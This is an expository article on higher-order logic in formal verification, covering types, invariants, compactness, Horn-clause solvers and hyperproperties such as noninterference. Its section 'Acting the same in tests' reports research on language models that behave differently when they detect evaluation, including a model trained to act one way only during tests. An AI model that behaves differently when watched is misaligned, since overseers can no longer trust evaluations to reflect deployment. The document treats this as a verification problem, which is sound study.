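# Higher-order logic for specifying and verifying the behaviour of machines

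## What are higher-order logic and formal verification?

Higher-order logic is a formal language for mathematics in which one can make claims about all functions, predicates or sets of a given kind. First-order logic, which most introductory courses teach, permits such general claims only about individual objects, such as numbers. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually with a computer checking the steps, to establish that a design for a machine or a program meets a written description of what it should do. The two subjects have been closely linked since the 1980s, when hardware researchers in Cambridge began using higher-order logic to describe circuits.

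Suppose a water tank holds ten units. A pump fills it and people draw water from it. A switch turns the pump on when the level falls to 2 and off when it reaches 8. The designer wants to be sure that the level always stays between 0 and 10.

### From first-order to higher-order formulas

First-order logic presupposes a fixed, non-empty domain of objects, which here are the possible states of the tank and some numbers. Terms name objects: a variable s, a constant 8, or a function applied to a term, as in Level(s). A predicate applied to terms gives a basic formula, such as PumpOn(s) or Level(s) ≥ 8. The connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and → (implies) build larger formulas from smaller ones, and the quantifiers ∀ (for all) and ∃ (there exists) turn them into general claims. If Step(s, s′) means that the tank can pass from state s to state s′ in one step, then a first-order formula about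 the switch is

∀s ∀s′. (Step(s, s′) ∧ Level(s′) ≥ 8) → ¬PumpOn(s′)

The formula means that the pump is off after any step that leaves the level at 8 or more. Both variables stand for single states. The grammar does not allow a ∀ in front of PumpOn or Step.

Higher-order logic lifts that restriction. Paulson (2018), in *Michael John Caldwell Gordon (FRS 1994)*, a memoir of the computer scientist who brought the logic into verification, illustrates the difference with a very small formula:

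∀P. (P(True) ∧ P(False)) → ∀x. P(x)

Here x ranges over truth values and P is a variable standing for a predicate. Whatever holds of True and of False holds of every truth value. Proofs about machines lean constantly on a formula of the same shape about time. If the moments are 0, 1, 2 and so on, the principle of induction is

∀P. (P(0) ∧ ∀t. (P(t) → P(t+1))) → ∀t. P(t)

A property that holds at the start, and that carries over from each moment to the next, holds at every moment. A first-order theory can only approximate this with an endless list of axioms, one for each property that somebody can write as a formula of the language. The higher-order version is a single sentence about every property there is. (Second-order logic stops at functions and predicates of individuals. Higher-order logic goes on to predicates of predicates, and upwards from there.)

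### Simple types

This freedom leads to contradiction unless it is restricted. If any predicate may apply to anything, including itself, we can define R as the property of not applying to itself, so that R(x) means ¬x(x). Then R(R) holds exactly when ¬R(R) holds, which is a contradiction. This is Russell's paradox, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Church’s Type Theory* (2006), its discovery played a crucial part in the development of type theory.

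The relevant version is from *A Formulation of the Simple Theory of Types* (Church, 1940). It starts with two basic types, one for individuals and one for truth values, and adds the rule that for any types α and β there is also a type of functions from α to β, now written α → β. Users may add other basic types for their subject, such as states and times. Every expression must have a type, but x(x) has none because x would need both type α → β and type α. R therefore cannot be written, so the contradiction does not arise.

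Higher-order logic needs no separate machinery for predicates and sets, because both are functions. A predicate of states is a function from states to truth values, with type state → bool in present-day notation. A set of states is the same function, and its members are the states that it maps to True. A relation takes its arguments one at a time. For example, Step takes a state and returns the predicate that holds of the possible next states. In the tank example, four types form a hierarchy.

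| Object | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| State | state | level 3, pump off |
| Run | time → state | one full history of the tank, with a state for each moment |
| Property of runs | (time → state) → bool | the level never goes above 10 |
| Property of sets of runs | ((time → state) → bool) → bool | at least one run in the set reaches level 8 |

A quantifier in higher-order logic can range over any of the four rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates most of them with a story about Sheila, who must get an ostrich and a cheetah from a hotel to a farm without leaving them alone together. A plan is a function from moments to states. "Acceptable" is a predicate of plans, "Proposals" is the set of plans under consideration, and the claim that Sheila has a way to do it is written ∃p. Proposals(p) ∧ Acceptable(p).

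*Church's Type Theory* and *Faithful Logic Embeddings in HOL* (2025) both give a short grammar in which a term is a constant, a variable, a function applied to an argument, or an abstraction λx. M, which denotes the function that takes x to M. For example, λn. 4n + 3 applied to 5 gives 23. A formula is a term of type bool. Even ∀ can be a constant, a function that takes a predicate and returns True if the predicate holds for every value of its argument type. In *The seven virtues of simple type theory*, Farmer (2008) treats "simple type theory" and "higher-order logic" as two names for one system. Most people in verification also use the terms this way, with HOL as the abbreviation.

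Under the standard semantics, α → β denotes the set of all functions from α to β, so that "every predicate" means every subset of the domain, whether or not anyone could define it. In Paulson's formula P therefore ranges over exactly four predicates, since there are four ways to send two truth values to two truth values. In the induction formula it ranges over uncountably many. (Henkin semantics, a rival reading, lets the quantifier range over a smaller collection.)

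### A machine and its specification

To prove anything about the tank one needs a mathematical model of it. Let a state consist of a level, which may be any whole number, and a pump setting. The tank starts at level 3 with the pump off; call this condition Init. The relation Step has two parts:

- While the pump is on, the level rises by one or stays where it is, depending on how much people draw. While the pump is off, the level falls by one or stays.
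- In the new state the pump is on if the new level is 2 or less, off if it is 8 or more, and otherwise as it was before.

A set of states, some initial states and a step relation make up a transition system. A run is a function r from time to states that starts properly and obeys the relation throughout:

Run(r) means Init(r(0)) ∧ ∀t. Step(r(t), r(t+1))

The specification, the formula that fixes what the tank may do, is also a predicate of runs:

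Safe(r) means ∀t. 0 ≤ Level(r(t)) ≤ 10

The model lets the level be any whole number, which matters because a notation that stopped at 10 could not represent an overflow. The specification would then be true whatever the switch did, so proving it would not show that the switch works.

Proving that the machine meets its specification means deriving ∀r. Run(r) → Safe(r), or in words, that every run r of the machine is safe. This theorem is a higher-order formula because it quantifies over r, which stands for a function.

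The condition "the level is between 0 and 10" holds at the start but does not survive every step, so induction cannot prove it directly. A state with level 10 and the pump on satisfies the condition, and the next state may have level 11. The tank never gets into that state, but the condition doesn't rule it out. The solution is to prove something stronger. Let Inv be the predicate "the level is between 2 and 8, with the pump on if it is 2 and off if it is 8". The initial state satisfies Inv. From any level between 3 and 7, one step changes the level by at most one, so it lands between 2 and 8, and the switch sets the pump correctly at either end. At 2 the pump is on, so the level stays or rises, and at 8 the pump is off, so the level stays or falls. Inv is therefore an invariant, which is a predicate that holds in every initial state and survives every step. Substituting "Inv holds of r(t)"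 for P in the induction formula shows that Inv holds at every moment of every run, so the level always stays between 2 and 8, and therefore between 0 and 10.

Proofs about real hardware follow a similar plan. In *Formalizing abstraction mechanisms for hardware verification in higher order logic*, Melham (1990) divides it into four steps: write a specification S of the required behaviour, write one for each kind of component, combine the components into a description D of the whole device, and prove that D satisfies S. In the tank example, the components are the flow of water and the switch, and "D satisfies S" means that D implies S. Melham stresses that such a theorem relates a model to a written specification, so it remains true even if the real tank overflows because the float sticks or somebody empties a bucket into it.

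### Proof, testing and exhaustive search

Church defined a formal proof as a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule of inference. A computer can check a proof because the definition depends only on the shapes of the formulas. Soundness connects those shapes with truth. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues call a rule sound if its conclusion holds in every model in which its premises hold, where a model is an interpretation of the symbols. Inferring B from A → B and A is sound, but inferring A from A → B and B is not. For example, a broken pump makes the water level fall, but a falling level doesn't prove that the pump is broken, because somebody may be running a bath. Sound rules derive only true theorems from true axioms. They do not guarantee that the axioms are true together, or even consistent,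 which Kumar and colleagues treat as a separate question.

Unlike a proof, no number of tests can show that a property always holds. At each step the tank can do one of two things, so a test of only twenty steps follows one of more than a million possible runs. However, tests can exercise the actual tank, including its float, while a proof deals with the model.

Model checking is closer to proof. A model checker is a program that explores every state a model can reach. For the tank, it would start from level 3 with the pump off, add every possible next state, and repeat until it found no new ones. It would find twelve states, none with a level outside 2 to 8. This settles the question about the model as firmly as the induction did, without anyone having to think of an invariant.

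Checking every state becomes harder as a design grows, because each additional on-off component can double the number of states. With 64 such components, there can be about 18 billion billion. Melham wrote in 1990 that exhaustive simulation of even moderately sized circuits was impossible. Model checkers can reduce the problem, for example by using compact data structures that represent huge sets of states at once, but the basic method still examines one finite design of one size. The induction, by contrast, carries over almost unchanged to a tank of any capacity N from 6 upwards, with the upper switch point at N − 2, so one proof covers all these tanks.

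### Proof assistants and where HOL came from

The tank's proof fits in a paragraph, but proofs about a processor can be very large. People make mistakes in them, so researchers write them with a proof assistant. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk's *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* describes a wide range of ways to divide the work, from the computer only checking a detailed proof that a person has written to the computer finding most of the proof with some human guidance.

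Church wrote his 1940 theory for logicians, as a foundation for mathematics. The design of the modern proof assistant came from Robin Milner's work on LCF ("Logic for Computable Functions"), a proof checker he developed at Stanford in 1972 for Dana Scott's logic of recursive functions. LCF stored whole proofs and ran short of memory, so after moving to Edinburgh around 1973, Milner set out to build a successor that would store only the theorems. In *From LCF to HOL*, Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early parts of a proof to make room for the later ones.

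Discarding the proof raises the question of whether the theorem was ever proved. Milner addressed this by making "theorem" a protected data type in a new programming language, ML. The only predefined values of that type are axioms, and only the rules of inference can produce new ones, so the language blocks any program that tries to make a theorem another way. The small piece of code that contains these rules is called the kernel. Users can build search procedures of any complexity around it, but as the University of Cambridge's *Publications on LCF and HOL* explains, those procedures must turn whatever they find into basic inferences for the kernel to check. A fault in the search may miss a proof, but it should not produce a false theorem. The kernel checks the steps in the same way whether a person or an AI system thought of them.

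Mike Gordon worked on Edinburgh LCF before turning to hardware, and moved to Cambridge in 1981. His first notation for circuits was, by his own account, "rather ad hoc", though he used it to verify a small computer. A colleague, Ben Moszkowski, showed how to express the notation's terms in ordinary predicate logic, so that its special law could be derived. The signal on a wire is a function from time to values, and a device is a relation between signals. Statements about devices therefore quantify over functions, which Church's higher-order logic already allowed. *Why higher-order logic is a good formalisation for specifying and verifying hardware* (Gordon, 1985) argues for using this logic, with worked examples ranging from an inverter to a sequential multiplier.

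Gordon's choice of higher-order logic was not popular. According to a story Paulson retells at third hand, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once told Gordon that "everything can be done in first-order predicate calculus", left the room, and came back to add "with suitable extensions". Paulson says he shared the general preference for first-order logic and resisted Gordon's choice until the late 1990s.

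Gordon built the new system by adapting Cambridge LCF, an improved version of Milner's program, and reinterpreting its types as ordinary sets. A stable release, HOL88, followed in 1988. *Computer Assisted Reasoning* (Boulton, Hurd and Slind, 2009) lists four mature descendants: HOL4, HOL Light, ProofPower and Isabelle/HOL. Two other widely used proof assistants, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, use a richer type theory, which *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) identifies as essentially the calculus of inductive constructions. Its types can depend on values, so "list of length n" can be a type. As in higher-order logic, users can quantify over predicates and functions.

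## What can first-order logic not say about a machine?

A first-order formula can describe the states s that the tank reaches in exactly two steps:

∃x ∃y. Init(x) ∧ Step(x, y) ∧ Step(y, s)

A longer formula does the same for three steps, or three hundred. That is enough for this tank, which has twelve reachable states. The one that takes longest to reach, level 4 with the pump off, takes eleven steps, so "reachable in at most eleven steps" covers them all. But a counter that can go on counting has no such bound. Describing its reachable states this way would take the infinitely long formula "reachable in 0 steps, or in 1, or in 2, and so on", and first-order formulas are finite. A short proof shows that no other first-order formula, or even an infinite set of them, can capture the idea indirectly.

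### Compactness and reachability

The proof uses the compactness theorem: if every finite subset of a set of first-order sentences has a model, then the whole set has a model. This follows from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a contradiction can be formally proved from any set of first-order sentences that has no model. Such a proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences, and those sentences have no model either.

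Suppose somebody offers a set T of first-order sentences about Init and Step, and claims that its models are exactly the machines that can reach every one of their states in finitely many steps. Add a new constant c, which names a state, and an endless list of further sentences:

- c is not reachable in 0 steps.
- c is not reachable in 1 step.
- c is not reachable in 2 steps, and so on.

Each of these negates a formula like the one above, so each is first-order. Any finite part of the enlarged set is true of a counter that starts at 0 and adds one at every step. The counter reaches all its states, so it satisfies T, and if k is the largest number of steps mentioned in the finite part, c can name the number k + 1. By compactness, the whole set has a model. In that model T is true, but no finite number of steps leads to c, so the claim about T was wrong.

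Leivant, in *Higher Order Logic*, a survey of the subject, proves the corresponding theorem for graphs with a path from one marked point to another. Much the same argument shows that no first-order theory has exactly the finite structures as its models. (The extra sentences are then "there are at least k objects", for every k.)

Writing down the steps shows that a machine can reach a particular state, and an invariant can often show that it cannot. The theorem rules out only a single first-order definition of reachability that works for every machine.

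### Reachability as a claim about all predicates

Second-order logic supplies that notion in one line. A state is reachable if and only if every predicate that is true initially and closed under steps is true of it:

Reach(s) means ∀P. ((∀x. Init(x) → P(x)) ∧ (∀x ∀y. (P(x) ∧ Step(x, y)) → P(y))) → P(s)

To see that this is right, first take a state that the machine does reach, and walk along the steps that lead there. P is true of the first state and each step carries it to the next, so P is true of s. For the other direction, let P be the predicate "reachable in finitely many steps". It is true initially and closed under steps, so if every such predicate is true of s, this one is. That last move needs the standard semantics, because there may be no first-order formula that defines this P. (Properties of whole sets of runs need quantifiers of a higher type again.)

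The definition also explains why invariants are the usual way to prove safety. Let Ok(x) mean that state x is acceptable, which for the tank is a level between 0 and 10. Every reachable state is acceptable exactly when there exists an invariant contained in the acceptable states:

∃I. (∀x. Init(x) → I(x)) ∧ (∀x ∀y. (I(x) ∧ Step(x, y)) → I(y)) ∧ (∀x. I(x) → Ok(x))

If such an I exists, it contains all reachable states, so they are all acceptable. Conversely, if all reachable states are acceptable, the set of reachable states can serve as I, and it is the smallest invariant. The tank's invariant Inv is exactly this set, which has twelve states. So a safe machine always has an invariant that proves it safe, and the difficulty is in finding one and writing it down.

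### How solvers look for the unknown predicate

Once somebody proposes a formula for I, the three conditions are ordinary first-order statements, and a solver can often check them automatically if the arithmetic is simple. Rümmer (2026), in *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification*, calls them initiation, consecution and sufficiency, and illustrates them with a program for Fibonacci numbers. The program starts with a = 0 and b = 1, replaces the pair (a, b) by (b, a + b) n times, and returns a. The property to prove is that the result is never negative. The obvious candidate, a ≥ 0, fails consecution in the same way as the tank's "between 0 and 10", because one pass of the loop from the state a = 0, b = −1 sets a to −1, even though the program never enters that state. Adding b ≥ 0 to the candidate fixes this.

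To automate the search, verification tools leave the invariant as an unknown symbol L and write the conditions as constrained Horn clauses. On the left of the arrow each clause has an ordinary constraint and possibly some unknown predicates. On the right it has a single unknown predicate or "false". With i as the number of passes so far, the Fibonacci program becomes

n ≥ 0 → L(n, 0, 1, 0)

i < n ∧ L(n, a, b, i) → L(n, b, a + b, i + 1)

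i ≥ n ∧ a < 0 ∧ L(n, a, b, i) → false

The claim about the program is true if and only if some interpretation of L makes all three clauses true for all values of the variables. One such interpretation is to read L(n, a, b, i) as "a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0". According to *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025), such clauses are now a standard intermediate format for verifying programs and smart contracts, and there is an annual competition for their solvers.

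Logicians count these clauses as first-order because no quantifier in them binds L. The second-order quantifier is now in the question we ask about the clauses. Kobayashi, Nishikawa and colleagues, in *Temporal Verification of Programs via First-Order Fixpoint Logic*, describe that question as whether some substitution for the predicate variables makes all the clauses valid. Asking whether such a substitution exists restates the ∃I of the earlier formula.

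Whether a search finishes can depend on its direction. *Symbolic Execution of Constrained Horn Clauses* (Weiser, Esen and Rümmer, 2026) gives the example of a loop that alternately adds 2 to x and subtracts 1, with the claim that x never ends below its starting value x₀. A forward search lists the values x₀, x₀ + 2, x₀ + 1, x₀ + 3 and so on, finds no violation, and never finishes. A backward search starts from the requirement x ≥ x₀. For a subtraction to preserve it, x must be at least x₀ + 1 beforehand. The addition before the subtraction ensures this if x ≥ x₀ − 1, which already follows from x ≥ x₀. This adds no new requirement, so the search stops with the invariant that x ≥ x₀, and x ≥ x₀ + 1 whenever a subtraction comes next.

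Many solvers use a method called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. As Rümmer describes it, the solver groups states by a few predicates and looks for a path from an initial group to an error. If it finds one, it checks whether the real program could follow that path. If not, the solver derives new predicates from the reason the path is impossible and uses them to split the groups more finely.

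Craig interpolation can extract candidate invariants. When a formula A implies a formula C, an interpolant is a formula that A implies, that implies C, and that contains only symbols common to both, apart from those of the background theory, such as + and ≥. Let A describe the first pass of the Fibonacci loop, and let C be the claim that a second pass ends with a ≥ 0. Their common symbols stand for the values of the variables between the two passes, and one interpolant is b ≥ 1. This is only a candidate because it concerns a single point in runs of a single length. It is a good candidate because b ≥ 1 together with a ≥ 0 is an invariant.

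The quantifier ∃I ranges over all sets of states, but a solver has to return a formula. Rümmer distinguishes clauses that have a solution from clauses that have one definable in the solver's language. Clauses can have a solution without having a definable one, and in that case the machine is safe and an invariant exists, but no formula in that language expresses one.

### Termination

Safety proofs concern what never happens. To claim that a machine eventually stops is to claim that it has no infinite run. The higher-order formula for this is

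∀P. (∃s. P(s)) → ∃m. P(m) ∧ ∀t. (Step(m, t) → ¬P(t))

In words, every non-empty set of states has a member from which no step stays inside the set. Mathematicians call a relation with this property well-founded, usually with the arrow reversed so that each step leads "down". An infinite run would violate the formula, since its states form a non-empty set and each of them has a step that stays inside it. Conversely, if some set violates the formula, a run can start at any state in the set and continue inside it for ever. *Automation of Mathematical Induction as part of the History of Logic* (2013) notes that the converse needs a weak form of the axiom of choice, because constructing the run requires choosing a next state at every step.

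Compactness also shows that first-order logic cannot express that a loop always stops. Take the loop "while x > 0, subtract 1 from x", which always stops when x starts as a natural number. Add constants c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, with the sentences Step(c₀, c₁), Step(c₁, c₂) and so on, where Step(a, b) means that one pass of the loop takes x from a to b. Any finite set of these sentences is true of the loop if c₀ names a large enough number. By compactness, any first-order theory that describes the loop therefore has a model in which all of them are true, and in that model the loop runs forever from c₀.

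Leivant proves the stronger result that no algorithm can turn every program into a first-order formula that is valid (true in every structure) exactly when the program halts on all inputs. By the completeness theorem, a computer can list the valid first-order formulas, so with such an algorithm it could also list the programs that halt on all inputs. Let fₙ be the function that the nth program on this list computes. The program that computes fₙ(n) + 1 on input n also halts on all inputs, so it belongs on the list, but it differs from the nth program on input n, for every n. Second-order logic does allow such a translation. The program halts on all inputs exactly when its equations for f, together with "x is a natural number", imply "f(x) is a natural number", where a natural number is anything with every property that 0 has and that adding one preserves.

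In practice, people usually prove termination by assigning each state a measure that drops with every step, in an ordering already known to have no infinite descent, rather than by working with the formula directly. *Computing and Proving Well-founded Orderings through Finite Abstractions* (2020) describes how this is done in ACL2, a proof assistant with a first-order logic, where the measures are ordinals. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity while keeping every descending sequence finite. The user almost always needs an invariant too, because the measure might drop only from states that the machine can reach. Kobayashi and colleagues automate part of this by replacing a termination claim with a stronger claim that Horn clauses can express. If the solver proves the stronger claim, the program terminates, but if the solver fails, the program may or may not terminate.

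### One axiom or infinitely many

Logicians call the endless list of induction axioms in a first-order theory a schema. Peano arithmetic, the usual first-order theory of the natural numbers, has one such axiom for each formula φ of its language:

(φ(0) ∧ ∀n. (φ(n) → φ(n+1))) → ∀n. φ(n)

A language has only countably many formulas, while the natural numbers have uncountably many subsets, so the induction schema has no axiom for most subsets. Leivant objects that people believe the schema's instances because they believe the second-order axiom, not because they have examined each instance. Leivant also objects that the schema depends on vocabulary. If an engineer adds a symbol for the level of the tank at time t, no existing instance contains it, so the engineer must add new instances before proving anything about the level by induction.

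Researchers in AI have faced the same choice. In the situation calculus, a logic for agents that act, a situation is a finite sequence of actions starting from an initial situation S₀. *Logic-Based Specification Languages for Intelligent Software Agents* states induction over situations as a single second-order axiom: any property that is true of S₀ and stays true after any further action is true of every situation.

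Leivant also reports a result that favours the schema. If we replace the schema with the single second-order axiom, but assume only that the sets defined by first-order formulas exist, the new theory proves exactly the same first-order theorems as before. It needs only finitely many axioms, which is impossible for Peano arithmetic in first-order form, but it proves more only if we assume that more sets exist.

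### A countdown from a nonstandard number

Under the standard semantics, the second-order induction axiom and two others together determine the structure of the natural numbers, which no schema can do. The three axioms are that 0 is not the successor of anything, that different numbers have different successors, and that induction holds for every P. Dedekind showed in the nineteenth century that any two structures satisfying them are copies of each other, a property called categoricity. In any such structure, the objects reached from 0 by taking successors finitely often include 0 and the successor of each of their members, so by induction they are all the objects there are. The first two axioms prevent the chain from returning to an earlier object, so every model is an endless chain 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, with nothing else in it.

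We can collect all the first-order sentences that are true of the natural numbers, provable or not, and add a constant c with the sentences c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The natural numbers satisfy any finite part of this collection if c names a large enough number. By compactness, the whole collection has a model, in which c is greater than every natural number and is called nonstandard. Because the collection includes the sentence "every number except 0 has a predecessor", c has a predecessor c − 1, which is also nonstandard.

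If the countdown loop starts with x = c, its values are c, c − 1, c − 2 and so on, and after any ordinary number of steps x is still greater than every ordinary number. Seen from outside the model, the loop never stops. Yet the first-order sentence "for every x there is an n such that n subtractions bring x to 0" is true in this model, because c counts as a finite number of steps there and n can be c itself.

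The induction schema does not exclude c, because it applies only to sets that a formula defines, and no formula defines the set of ordinary numbers. Such a formula would be true of 0, and of n + 1 whenever it was true of n. The schema would then make it true of c, which is not an ordinary number. The second-order axiom excludes c because it applies to every set, whether or not a formula defines it.

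### The case for staying first-order

Despite these limits, John McCarthy held that first-order logic suffices "with suitable extensions", and the extensions have turned out to be substantial. The oldest is coding, which represents a finite run, as a list, by a single number. For example, the levels 3, 2, 3 become 2⁴ × 3³ × 5⁴ = 270,000, where each exponent is a level plus one. Gödel showed how to decode such lists with formulas that use only addition and multiplication. "State s is reachable" can then be written in first-order arithmetic as "some number encodes a run that ends in s".

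Set theory makes the coding much easier. Its usual axioms are first-order, and their quantifiers range over sets, which include functions, predicates and infinite runs. One can copy the second-order definitions of reachability and well-foundedness almost word for word, replacing "for every predicate P" with "for every set P". TLA+, Leslie Lamport's language for specifying systems, uses first-order set theory for its data and adds a few operators, such as "always" and "eventually", to describe runs. Engineers can state everything in this section in TLA+ without a higher-order quantifier.

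McCarthy worked on recursive programs in the late 1970s, building on ideas of Robert Cartwright. The program f(x) = f(x) calls itself for ever, but every function satisfies it when it is read as an equation, so the equation does not imply that the program never returns a value. McCarthy's remedy was a minimisation schema. For each function g that can be expressed in the language, if g satisfies the program's equation, then f agrees with g wherever f has a value. The function with no values satisfies the equation, so taking it as g proves that f has no values either.

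A later translation handles loops in a similar spirit. Lin (2015), in *A Formalization of Programs in First-Order Logic with a Discrete Linear Order*, gives each program variable an extra argument that counts passes through the loop. The countdown becomes

X(0) = X, and X(n+1) = X(n) − 1 for every n

N is the smallest n for which X(n) > 0 is false

X′ = X(N)

where X and X′ are the values before and after the loop. To prove that the loop terminates, one proves that some n makes X(n) > 0 false. If a loop runs for ever, its axioms contradict each other, since no N of the required kind exists. Lin uses the method to verify a division algorithm with one loop inside another, and needs no loop invariants, only recurrences and ordinary induction. For properties of lists, Lin considers a second-order induction axiom and then does without it, by using induction on the length of the list.

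This strong reply shows that first-order logic can express reachability and termination, provided that the natural numbers or sets are given. Lin presupposes a type of natural numbers, and Gödel's coding presupposes arithmetic. But first-order axioms for numbers or sets, if consistent, do not fix the intended model, because they also have models with nonstandard numbers. In such a model, a number may encode a "run" with a nonstandard number of steps, and the formula for "reachable" may then be true of states that no finite run reaches.

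### Where the gap shows up

Proofs from first-order axioms can be trusted even when the axioms have unintended models, because whatever follows from the axioms is true in all their models, including the intended one. But some statements that are true in the intended model have no proof, because they are false in an unintended one. *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, which used a first-order prover on programs with linked data, notes that when the axioms only approximate "reachable by following pointers", the prover can fail to confirm a true statement, but anything it confirms is true of real memory.

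Sometimes nonstandard models do not affect what can be proved. Elad and Shoham (2024), in *Axe ’Em*, give the example of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. It has nonstandard models, but its axioms prove every sentence of its language that is true of the natural numbers.

Their main example is Paxos, a protocol by which computers on a network agree on a value over a series of numbered rounds. In a simplified version, the computers may propose a value only if it is "safe" or if they proposed it in an earlier round, and only one value is safe. It should follow that they never propose two different values. To keep the proof automatic, the model replaces round numbers with objects in a first-order total order, but the solver then finds a counterexample. An unsafe value appears in an infinitely descending chain of rounds, where each proposal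 is permitted by an earlier one. This cannot happen with real rounds, because they have a first round. Two instances of the induction schema, one for each of the two values, remove the counterexample by requiring that if some round proposes the value, there is an earliest round that does. In that round the value has no earlier proposal to rely on, so it must be safe, and the proof succeeds.

Users do not always see such a counterexample. *Bounded Quantifier Instantiation for Checking Inductive Invariants* (2017) reports that when an invariant is right for finite systems but not for infinite ones, solvers typically answer "unknown" or time out. Elad and Shoham therefore built a tool that picks the induction instances automatically, and tested it on 20 examples from network protocols and programs with linked data. It found the Paxos axioms in a couple of seconds. Its usually faster method uses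 a counterexample to find the missing axiom. That method failed on two examples where trying simple formulas one after another succeeded.

Higher-order logic rules out the nonstandard models only if "every predicate" means every subset. The rules that HOL proof assistants use also hold under Henkin semantics, where the range of P may omit the set of ordinary numbers. A model can then contain the nonstandard number c again.

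## What can be said by quantifying over policies and sets of runs?

Safety and termination are requirements on individual runs. The tank is safe, for example, if it does not overflow in any run. Other requirements compare runs. A login page should look the same to a stranger whether or not a given person has an account, and this cannot be checked from a single visit.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a general theory of such requirements. They model a machine as the set of its possible runs, and a requirement as the set of machines that meet it. They call this set of sets of runs a hyperproperty. If we write run for the type time → state, a hyperproperty has type (run → bool) → bool, the last of the four types in the tank example.

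### Noninterference

Noninterference is the requirement that secret inputs make no difference to what the public can observe. Suppose a machine receives a public and a secret input at the start and then produces public outputs. If T is its set of runs, then

NI(T) means ∀r ∀r′. (T(r) ∧ T(r′) ∧ PubIn(r(0)) = PubIn(r′(0))) → ∀t. PubOut(r(t)) = PubOut(r′(t))

NI holds of T when any two runs in T that agree on the public input also agree on the public outputs. The variables r and r′ have type run and T has type run → bool, so NI has the type of a hyperproperty.

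To see why no check of single runs can decide this, take machines that have one secret bit and no public input, and that print one bit. Consider two runs:

- Run a: the secret is 0 and the machine prints 0.
- Run b: the secret is 1 and the machine prints 1.

Let a be a run in which the secret is 0 and the machine prints 0, and b a run in which the secret is 1 and the machine prints 1. A machine that always prints 0 can produce a, a machine that always prints 1 can produce b, and neither leaks anything. If a check that examines each run separately accepts both machines, it must accept both a and b. It therefore also accepts the machine whose only runs are a and b, even though that machine prints its secret.

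A finite part of each of two runs is enough to expose a violation, so we can again use the ordinary proof method for safety. We run two copies of the machine side by side, so that a state of the combined machine is a pair of states, and prove that if the public inputs agreed at the start, the public outputs always agree. This is a safety property of the combined machine, so we can prove it with an invariant such as "everything that affects the public output has the same value in both copies". Clarkson and Schneider prove that the same reduction works with k copies whenever k runs are enough to expose any violation.

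Some machines make arbitrary choices, so even two runs with the same secret may differ. A looser requirement is that every output possible with one secret is possible with every other. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit h. It meets the requirement, since both outputs are always possible. If a programmer settles the open choice by always outputting h, the new system has only runs that the old one had, yet it reveals the secret. Engineers normally feel free to settle open choices as they like because removing runs can never break a property of single runs, but it can break this hyperproperty.

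### When no fixed number of runs is enough

Suppose a system splits a secret into k shares, and an attacker who collects all k can reconstruct it. The system must therefore never output all k shares, even across different runs. Showing a violation of this requirement may take k runs, since each run might output only one share. If the requirement covers every k, each violation can still be shown with finitely many runs, but no fixed number is enough for all violations.

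Averages are harder still. Let RespTimes(r) be the set of response times in run r, in seconds. A service contract might require

MeanOK(T) means mean(λx. ∃r. T(r) ∧ RespTimes(r)(x)) ≤ 1

The λ-term denotes the set of all response times in all runs. It has type real → bool, so mean has type (real → bool) → real, and MeanOK has the same type as NI. No finite set of finite observations can refute the claim that a machine meets the contract. Even if the response times in a thousand recorded runs average five seconds, the machine's other runs may contain enough quick responses to bring the mean below one second.

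Clarkson and Schneider note that an infinite set of numbers needs a special definition of "mean", and may have no mean. The formula is also flawed for practical use because a set contains each number only once, so a delay that almost every customer experiences counts no more than a very rare one. Customers care about an average weighted by probability. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, introduce a logic in which quantifiers over runs can return an expected value, a maximum or a minimum instead of true or false.

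Their motive is that plain noninterference is too strict. Even a password checker violates it, because rejecting a wrong guess reveals something about the password. They replace it with a limit on the leak, such as

max over guesses g of P(the password is g) ≤ λ

They check such a claim by sampling runs. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average, and extreme value theory helps estimate a maximum from a sample. The result is a statistical guarantee rather than a proof, but the method needs no model of the machine's inner workings.

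### Acting the same in tests

Noninterference can also express a requirement on AI systems: that a system acts the same whether or not it is told that it is being tested. The notice about testing takes the place of the secret, the task is the public input, and the system's actions are the public outputs:

∀r ∀r′. (T(r) ∧ T(r′) ∧ Task(r(0)) = Task(r′(0))) → ∀t. Action(r(t)) = Action(r′(t))

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a harmless violation. Researchers trained a language model to add type hints (optional notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code during evaluations but not in deployment. Code is acceptable with or without hints, so nobody would object to a single answer. The difference appears only when one compares two answers to the same task.

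The requirement matters because developers decide whether to release a model based partly on tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that can detect a test may behave better than it would in deployment, or worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned being evaluated.

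If the formula were proved and the system acted acceptably on a task in the test, it would also act acceptably on the same task in deployment, provided that what is acceptable depends only on the task and the actions. The formula alone doesn't require good behaviour, since a system that misbehaves in the same way in both settings satisfies it.

The easiest way to satisfy the formula is to keep the notice from the system, but a model may still recognise a test from the task itself. The formula does not require the same behaviour on a contrived test task and a real one, because they are different tasks. A language model's output is also usually partly random, so two runs may differ even if the notice has no influence. The appropriate version for such systems is probabilistic noninterference, which Ahmadian and Torfah express as a limit on how much the probability of an output can differ between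 runs with the same public inputs.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a form of probabilistic noninterference for every program in a small language for AI agents, including agents that write and run code. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes. It applies to information flow through the agent's program, so it does not establish whether the language model inside can infer that it is being tested.

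### Comparing a policy with all others

A policy is a function from states to actions. The claim that no other policy has higher expected utility is

Optimal(π) means ∀π′. EU(π′) ≤ EU(π)

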